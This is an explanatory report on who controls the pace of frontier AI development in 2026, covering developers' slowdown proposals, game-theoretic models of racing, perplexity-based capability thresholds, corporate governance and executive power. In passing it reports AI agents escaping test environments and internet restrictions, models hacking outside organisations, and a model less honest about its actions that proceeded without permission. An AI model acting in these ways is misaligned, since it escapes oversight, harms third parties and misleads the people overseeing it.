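# Who decides the course of frontier AI development, and who can change it

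## What there is to decide, and who can decide it now

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems built so far. A small number of companies, the *frontier developers*, train them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI) in the United States, and several firms in China. The *trajectory* of frontier AI is what these companies build, how fast, in what order and under what limits. In the summer and autumn of 2026, the heads of several American developers said publicly that this work needed to slow and that no company could slow it alone. The US president, state legislators and China's foreign ministry took positions, and much of the argument since has been about who gets to decide.

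### Six decisions

Nobody chooses a trajectory in one stroke. It builds up out of smaller decisions, and the power over them lies in different places.

A developer starts a *training run*, in which a large cluster of chips adjusts a model's internal numbers (its weights) over weeks or months. Its staff use the model internally, often before customers do. The company releases the model, either as a service on computers it controls or as "open weights", a file that anyone can download and keep. It may also use the model to help build the next one. If AI systems come to do that work with little or no human involvement, the result is *recursive self-improvement*. This is already partly under way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure in June that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code.

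Two more decisions concern all developers at once. One is how fast to advance the frontier. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses *pacing the frontier* to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a country or worldwide. The other is whether to set a ceiling, a level of capability or risk that no developer may pass.

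The group's proposals affect different decisions in the list. A temporary pause would stop all improvement of frontier models. A rule on computing power would make companies spend, say, 70% of it on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving little for training. Another rule would let only models at least nine months old help with AI research, which would restrict how companies build successors but not what they release. A risk ceiling, perhaps a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month as judged by outside assessors, would let each company choose how to stay below it.

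In the United States, powers over the six decisions stood roughly like this in late 2026:

| Decision | Who makes it | Who can block it | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | The developer | The developer; the federal government, if it made a rule | The developer can halt a run part-way |
| Using a model inside the company | The developer | The developer; outside evaluators can only warn | The developer can withdraw the model, but cannot undo what the model has done |
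| Releasing a model | The developer | The developer; the federal government, which has done so | Either of them, if the model runs on the company's machines; nobody, once people have downloaded the weights |
| Using a model to build its successor | The developer | The developer; the federal government, if it made a rule | The developer can stop, but the successor keeps what it has gained |
| Setting a pace for all developers | Nobody yet; the federal government could within the US | Any developer or country that carries on defeats a voluntary pace | Whoever set it |
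| Setting a ceiling | Nobody yet; the federal government could within the US | Any developer or country able to pass it and willing to | Whoever set it, though a model already above the line continues to exist |

The entries for developers are based on past events. OpenAI stopped training its model GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. The government has also used its power over releases. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Washington had forced Anthropic to take models offline and had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The entries that end "if it made a rule" have weaker support. AI Futures Project thinks the government could require pacing today with almost no preparation, but no one has tried this.

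State governments play almost no part in these decisions. California and New York already require developers to disclose some information, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes, but disclosure alone doesn't stop a developer from doing anything. On 4 September, the lawmakers who led the writing of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to coordinate a slower pace among themselves, which they thought was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

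Outsiders have the most control over releases, which come late in a model's development. The companies' own researchers worry most about AI that speeds up AI research, and that danger arises earlier, in training and internal use. If a government blocks a release, the company can still use the model internally.

### Control and the right to it

Suppose one boiler heats a block of flats, and only the tenant in the basement has a key to the boiler room. That tenant has *control in fact*, the practical power to start, stop or change the heating, whether or not they have a right to. The residents' committee has *authority*, a recognised right to set a temperature that everyone else, including that tenant, has a duty to respect.

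Whether the committee deserves that authority is a question of *legitimacy*, which can be moral or social. The committee's authority is morally legitimate if something justifies it, such as a fair election. It is socially legitimate if the residents accept it as justified, which they might do out of habit even if the last election was rigged.

*Standing* is the right to speak on a decision or to challenge it. In law, it is the right to bring a case. Every leaseholder has standing at the residents' meeting, but the family across the yard, who breathe the smoke from the chimney, may have none. *Contestability* is the degree to which someone can challenge a decision in front of a body that can change it. A tribunal offers very little contestability if it doesn't hear a complaint about January's heating until June.

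The residents may never agree on what heating is for, because a pensioner wants to be warm and a student wants low bills. They can still vote to set the heating to 19 degrees until 1 March, then vote again. A *provisional settlement* like this is a rule that binds for now, includes a way to reopen it, and does not require anyone to give up their view of what ultimately matters.

Developers have practical control over frontier AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that commercial racing is dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself at all, when the company proposing a slowdown is also winning the race. This objection to the companies' authority would stand even if they used their control well. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, set a stricter standard for control, which requires identifiable people who can detect a problem,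 challenge the decision and stop it in time, and who answer for failing to. By that standard, even the developers may not have control. The paper observes that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, with no structure to connect them.

### The letter and the September exchange

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that every company and country faced competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that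 the means to slow down together did not exist.

The signers were a small share of the workforce but included senior leaders. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprints a tally, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff signed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist were among them. Both companies endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording, Axios reported.

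On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for a slower pace now. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that AI agents at OpenAI had recently escaped a test environment and attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make models safe and that outsiders confirm it, not that training halts.

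His plan has three steps. First, each developer would take in *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though he thinks some of these would need government help to be lawful. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, the only one a company can take alone. Embedded evaluators don't directly slow development, but they let rivals find out whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down.

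Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. A day later he added that companies could begin without waiting for a law or an exemption from antitrust rules, which bar competitors from colluding. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details still needed work, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount.

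President Trump rejected a slowdown in AI development. On 13 September he conceded that the authorities "can put guardrails" on the technology but said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Yeni Safak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. Two weeks later, just after a summit with Xi Jinping, he ruled out both slowing development and cooperating with China. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reason: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

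China's foreign ministry objected after Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together. The harsher phrase "Cold War playbook", which TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* attributed to Beijing, came from an editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

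### Why nobody offers to slow down alone

In a simple model, two companies each choose whether to pace their development or race. If both pace, each gets a payoff of 4, because they share a large market at little risk of disaster. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3, because it takes the market but faces the danger its haste creates. The other falls behind and gets 0.

| One company's payoff | The rival paces | The rival races |
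|---|---|---|
| It paces | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival paces, pacing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing does at least as well as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. A company that puts the chance at 60% expects 2.4 from pacing and 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though it would prefer that both pace. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, or *stag hunt*, in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but each goes after a hare if he doubts that the other will turn up.

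Suppose the lone racer's payoff is 5 instead of 3, because whoever arrives first takes nearly everything. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which exceeds the 4*p* from pacing for every possible *p*, so the company races even if it is certain its rival will pace. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Trust does not help, because each side would break an agreement even if it knew the other was keeping it. Both will pace only if something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty or the prospect of later retaliation.

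Axios calls the companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma. It says everyone is safer slowing together and anyone who slows alone loses, but that fits both games, since a lone pacer gets 0 in each. The games differ in whether a company would still race if it were sure its rival was pacing, and the complaint that nobody can slow down alone doesn't show whether it would.

The 2/3 threshold also depends on the assumed payoffs. If a lone pacer got 1 instead of 0, say because its customers valued caution, pacing would be the better choice whenever the chance that others pace too was above one half. If a lone racer got 3.5 instead of 3, that chance would have to exceed four fifths. OpenAI's two-week pause suggests that a developer loses little by pacing alone for a short time, so the claim that no one can slow down alone is best read as a claim about months or years.

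Which game the companies are in depends a good deal on how dangerous racing is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the top speed. Once the leading firm's capability outruns safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that ends all their profits. The paper compares two simple patterns, racing and pacing, and a pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm gains by departing from it. Only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, and only pacing is when the risk is high. In between, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, much as in the stag hunt.

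Their model also gives a rough estimate of how much danger would make pacing better for firms than racing. For two firms level with each other and with safety research, pacing together is better than racing together once the hazard, suitably averaged, reaches (1 − *g*) times the rate at which profits grow when both race. If profits grew by 10% a year at full speed and safety research moved at half that speed, the threshold would be about a 5% chance of disaster per year. These firms count only their own lost profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. This is the best argument in the model for embedded evaluators.

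*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to estimate how much of the danger comes from rivalry. In its baseline case, the probability of catastrophe is 75.0% when labs race and 4.1% when a common rule sets the same research effort for all of them. Removing the prize for arriving first closes more than nine tenths of that gap. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its effort on safety lowers the probability only to 53.6%. These percentages depend on the paper's assumptions and are not forecasts, but the comparison suggests that a safety quota that leaves the prize in place addresses the smaller part of the problem.

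The American companies talk as if they were in an assurance game with one another. They offer to limit their pace if the others do, and they ask for ways to check compliance. This is weak evidence of what they would do, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would make the same offer in the hope that its rivals accepted. Chinese experts quoted in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, have a similar suspicion about the United States. They regard both the American calls to slow down and the American refusals as ways of containing China. If they are right, Washington and its companies most want to keep racing while China holds back.

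Amodei's position depends on who the rival is. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants developers in democratic countries to reassure one another, but that any slowdown must not let China overtake. In a second essay, on 30 November, he still argued that a pause was infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might get there first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reads this as referring to a pause that China does not join, and complains that Amodei never says whether he would want one that included everybody. His answer would show which game he thinks the two countries are in.

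Some philosophers doubt that racing to AGI is a state's only rational choice. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They then lower racing alone to 3, since coming first may not bring lasting dominance, and mutual racing to 1, since a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Racing now only ties with restraint if the rival holds back, but it still wins (1 against 0) if the rival races, so on those figures a state with any doubt about its rival should race. Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a state can make its rival less likely to race, by holding back itself and by deterrence and cooperation.

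Trump's remarks fit neither game well. He has compared the fears about AI to "hoaxes". If there is no disaster to avoid, two countries that race do no worse than two that hold back, so the dilemma disappears and the country in front should keep going. His other reason, that America leads by a lot, is harder to reconcile with the game-theory models. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that the incentive to race is strongest when two states are nearly level. A state with a long lead has room to pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough, although its rival may then race to catch up. KPBS reports that, by some measures, Chinese AI models are already as capable as American ones, which would put the two countries close to the point where the incentive to race is strongest.

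## The view that developers should set the pace

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI argue that developers should start setting the pace now, while governments work out lasting rules, because developers know the models best and can act within days. They do not ask to govern AI permanently.

### What the developers know

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger from AI depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well its researchers can see what the model is doing, what safeguards the company adds and whether it holds the model back when something looks wrong. People inside the company make these choices, often before anyone outside knows that the model exists. A regulator who has never trained a model could order a delay but might have little idea how the company should use the time.

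In his September essay, Amodei recalled the first calls for a pause, in 2023, which he thought made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people much, so studying them would have taught researchers little about later, dangerous models. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn from the ways today's models go wrong. If so, the value of a delay depends on what researchers could do with it at the time, and they can judge that better than a legislature can.

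Companies can also move faster than lawmakers. The Indian Express quotes Amodei as saying that, because lawmaking is slow, companies should agree on voluntary standards while the legislative work goes on. Such an agreement might not need many companies, since Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judges that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that the others will find it hard to catch up.

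Amodei thinks one company can lead the others to improve, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit picks Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. OpenAI quickly promised to admit embedded evaluators, which fits this account. thezvi questions the recruitment story because someone who wants to work at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of. He also objects that the strategy draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as to better safety. Amodei concedes that a leading company has more influence on the others but also speeds up the field.

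The developers do know more than anyone else, but they have not always shared what they know promptly. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the summer's incidents. In July, Anthropic announced that its staff had gone through 141,000 test runs, a search nobody outside the company could have made, and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. But Google disclosed in September, only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected an intruder about a week before OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible.

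Companies also choose how much outsiders may learn. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors speed up too. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but part of the developers' advantage then comes from withholding information. A government inspector with a right to see the same files would share much of that advantage.

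### Who decides inside a company

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI says people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems, even though AI agents now do much of the work. The people who make these decisions vary by company.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public describes two centres of power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are barred from directly owning Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their own company. An investor who thinks Anthropic is moving too slowly or too fast can sell but cannot outvote the co-founders. The trustees are the more independent check, since they would gain nothing directly from a higher share price and could elect directors willing to replace the chief executive.

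OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, allowed the change in return for commitments. The directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the foundation can require precautions, including stopping a release. This arrangement has two weaknesses. At the start, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so one group was largely supervising itself. The power to stop releases also does not cover training or internal use.

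The other large American developers have no comparable body. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, as Musk does at SpaceX. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half the votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Even if Hassabis favours a slower pace, Alphabet can overrule him. If developers set the pace, the decision belongs to a few dozen people, and at three of the five companies one or two founders can make the final decision.

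Formal power can also fail when someone tries to use it. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit had the authority to dismiss Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at some $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

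A law firm's review later found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, so nobody knows what the staff would have done if the directors had been trying to stop a dangerous project. Still, the episode showed that employees and an investor held actual control, whatever the company's legal documents said. Employees can also use that power in favor of caution. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, as thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

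### Limits that rise with safeguards

To set a pace together, companies need to agree on when to slow down. OpenAI's leaders made two proposals in November 2026. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the more general one in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay.

They propose two principles. First, there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned AI, one with the goals its makers intended, might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. These limits can loosen as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow. Second, developers should be subject to a series of *capability thresholds*, measured levels of ability at which stated safeguards become necessary. Before going past a threshold, a developer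 would have to demonstrate that its safeguards were good enough.

For the first threshold, they would focus on monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Researchers now rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Brockman says in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that this method may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

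A week earlier, on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a way to measure the thresholds. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that developers should track perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Ordinary benchmarks become too easy as models improve, as the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 had by about the time of GPT-4. Perplexity has stayed useful across all of OpenAI's models, and Pachocki thinks it will remain so even if AI takes over more of the research.

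A language model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next one. If a text has *N* tokens, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp( −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N* ), with *n* = *N*.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a text, so a perfect predictor would score 1. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, the negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 0.223 and 2.303, which average 1.151. The exponential of 1.151 is about 3.16, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens.

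OpenAI publishes the log-perplexity, which is the average before the last step (1.151 in the example). The second and third columns below convert its figures, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
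| 0.76 (a later model) | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | Pachocki expects new transformative abilities but does not know which |

Small changes in the score have accompanied very large changes in what models can do, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score. He therefore proposes that developers commit to not crossing a certain level until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. He thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as soon as 2027, and that safety research probably won't keep up. But he named no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes.

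### Why the scores compare poorly

A shared limit needs a score that means the same thing at every company. According to Mint's *Explained*, two models can be compared on perplexity if they process the same text and split it into tokens in the same way. Developers currently use different texts and different ways of splitting them into tokens.

How a model cuts text into tokens can have a large effect on its log-perplexity. The model in the earlier example gave the four-token text a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.01. If another company's model gave the same text the same probability but cut one word in two, making five tokens, its log-perplexity would be 0.921 instead of 1.151. That is a fifth lower, though the model predicts the text no better. OpenAI's score fell by about a fifth between GPT-3.5 and the recent models that worry Pachocki. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure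 of Intelligence*, thezvi says OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in how its models cut text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Companies could fix this fault by dividing by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens. Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI measures its models on internal code that outsiders cannot see, and a rival's model might do badly on that code because it was trained on different material rather than because it is less capable. A common test text would have to stay secret so that developers could not train on it. Someone all the companies trusted would have to keep the text and run the test, and they do not have such a person yet.

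Pachocki himself concedes the more basic problem that perplexity misses improvements made after the first stage of training. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increased what models could do without lowering their perplexity. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. A limit based on perplexity alone would have registered almost no progress in the years when reasoning models arrived. Goemans (2026) argues more generally that rules attached to a model become less effective as more of the progress comes from outside the base model. OpenAI does propose to use other evaluations alongside perplexity, and a limit would have to rely heavily on them.

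Nobody knows how low the score can go, though it cannot reach zero because text is never fully predictable. Pachocki expects that near the minimum, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger jumps in ability. If thresholds were set at equal intervals, each would then be more dangerous to cross than the one before. A developer close to a limit could also make its model slightly worse at predicting the test text while improving it in other ways.

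Perplexity may still be a better measure than the amount of computing power used in training, which regulators have usually relied on. A METR employee whom thezvi quotes prefers perplexity because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Perplexity already has a good record as a warning sign for a company monitoring its own models, but it is much less ready to be the basis of a promise between rivals.

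### How far AI should exceed people

The two principles of 30 November call for different kinds of judgement. A developer's staff know more than almost anyone about whether a monitor reliably catches a model that lies. How much smarter than people AI should become is not a technical question, and Altman and Brockman write that society must answer it. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reprints, Altman adds that monitoring and alignment will limit progress for now, but that society will have to decide "soon".

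They name no body through which society could do this. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific. It suggested an international authority able to inspect the most capable projects, and raised the idea of an agreed yearly limit on the growth of AI capability. According to The Decoder, OpenAI again wanted an international body that could slow AI development earlier in 2026. The November proposal includes thresholds and a measure but no such institution. Until someone creates one, the companies that write the shared standards will also set the ceiling by default, since development may continue whenever a model passes every threshold. Their expertise is a good reason to let them design the tests, but hardly a reason to let them choose the ceiling.

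### What companies have done alone

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of its AI agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Separately, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Brockman also said that OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive so that the engineers could work on protecting its systems.

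On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage, from November to January, while smaller-scale research continued. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were following.

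Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its staff will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though they may use it for safety and security research. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait longer than that.

Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right commercially, since six weeks is half the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest rival. However, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks. A small effect is plausible when one company delays one stage of its work while its smaller experiments and its rivals' work continue. The estimate comes from a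 model of AI progress and could be well off, but even an effect five times as large would postpone those capabilities by only about two weeks. A company acting alone bears most of the commercial disadvantage of a slowdown and delays dangerous capabilities very little, which is a strong reason for companies to act together.

### Agreements between competitors

Hassabis has proposed a standards body for frontier AI. thezvi reported that by the end of September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to form one by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Such a body could settle how to measure perplexity, hold the secret test text and decide what counts as an adequate monitor. It would probably be quicker than a legislature to revise a test that had stopped working. However, Meta and SpaceX were not among the planners, and the body's standards would bind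 only the companies that accept them.

American courts treat an agreement among competitors to restrict output as one of the plainest violations of antitrust law, and a promise among rivals not to train better models before a certain date looks much like such an agreement. Good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Judges have reason to be wary of such arguments. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. That agreement also concerned the pace of a technology, and it harmed the public.

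Companies take much less legal risk by agreeing on common tests and sharing incident reports than by agreeing on a timetable, though a timetable would slow development more. Altman sees no need to wait for an exemption, while Amodei expects to need government help. Both can be right if Altman means standards and Amodei means limits on speed. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a plan, but a favourable answer would not stop a state attorney general or a private company from suing.

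### Interest, secrecy and broken promises

Karpf's complaint that the company proposing the slowdown is also winning the race belongs to an older line of criticism. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued in his 2023 book *Techlash* that when governments leave gaps in regulation, technology companies write the rules to suit their own interests. A leading AI company stands to gain from common limits. They could preserve its lead, and safety standards it helped write would probably resemble its existing practices.

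Defenders can answer that a proposal may be right even if it serves a company's interests, and that these companies have made sacrifices. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June, which Amodei says probably used up much of its lead of several months. OpenAI abandoned a finished model. But investors have not always treated caution as a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the essay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. Amodei himself, quoted by thezvi, writes that nobody should regard self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

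A sharper objection, from Tech Trenches, is that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Only the company knew the original date, only it will know when training starts, and it decides when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day wait has the same problem, because Anthropic draws the line between capabilities research and safety research, and that line is often unclear. For instance, a better way to train a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. The same article partly answers the objection. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share filing of 26 October, where a false statement could have legal consequences, so the author believes that something really was delayed. Embedded evaluators could confirm more if the company lets them see the relevant records and publish what they find.

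Even perfect verification would not settle what happens to a company that breaks its word. In September, when OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic hold back its next top models in return until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up first. Anthropic had not promised to do this and was free to release Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it did on 9 November. The release shows how little a company that slows down first can count on others to follow. OpenAI's leaders complain of the same uncertainty, writing that they make serious safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

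The Race to the Top rewards good conduct with recruits, customers and reputation, but hardly penalizes bad conduct. These rewards may be enough to spread practices that take little effort and are easy to see, such as publishing a risk report. They are much less effective at restraining a company that expects to win most of the market by continuing while the others wait. Courts might impose a penalty in some cases, as Florida's attorney general hopes with a motion against OpenAI, but the companies have not given one another any power to punish. Amodei himself concludes, in remarks quoted by UA.News, that only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

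## The view that the national executive should decide

A government can punish developers for breaking a promise to slow down, but developers cannot punish one another. The US president and executive departments control the armed forces, the intelligence agencies, export licences and a large budget for buying AI. In 2026 they used several of these powers on frontier developers.

### The case for executive control

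The argument is strongest in war. Suppose an air-defence system relies on an AI model that its maker trained to refuse some kinds of target. If the model refuses during an attack, the company's managers have in effect overruled the officers in charge. Those officers answer to a president whom voters can replace, but voters have no say over who runs the company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports.

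The executive also has information that others lack. Its intelligence agencies may learn that a foreign government is trying to steal a model or use it for hacking, and publishing the evidence could expose their sources. The executive can act faster than Congress, which may spend years on a bill. On 12 June, the Commerce Department got two models withdrawn worldwide in one evening.

Even critics accept part of this case. Anthropic, which made the two models, grants in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a president may need to act against a model that threatens national security. Both object to how the administration acted.

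The speed of executive decisions matters most in an emergency. It is a weaker reason to let the executive alone decide how fast AI should advance over several years, because a legislature has time to debate that.

### Staying ahead of China

In May 2026, Trump put off signing an order on AI, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. On 13 September he conceded that the authorities could impose guardrails, but the next day he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 4 October he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

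In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

By then Trump accepted that AI had risks to manage, but he still put staying ahead of China first. His choice of an intelligence chief to run the task force suggests that he sees the risks mainly as a security matter for officials to handle, rather than a reason for public rules.

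### An order that asks for volunteers

The administration became interested in controlling releases after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. By 20 May the White House had an order ready and had invited the heads of five companies to watch Trump sign it the next day. The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the guests were already in the air. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Sacks reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that voluntary review would become a licensing system.

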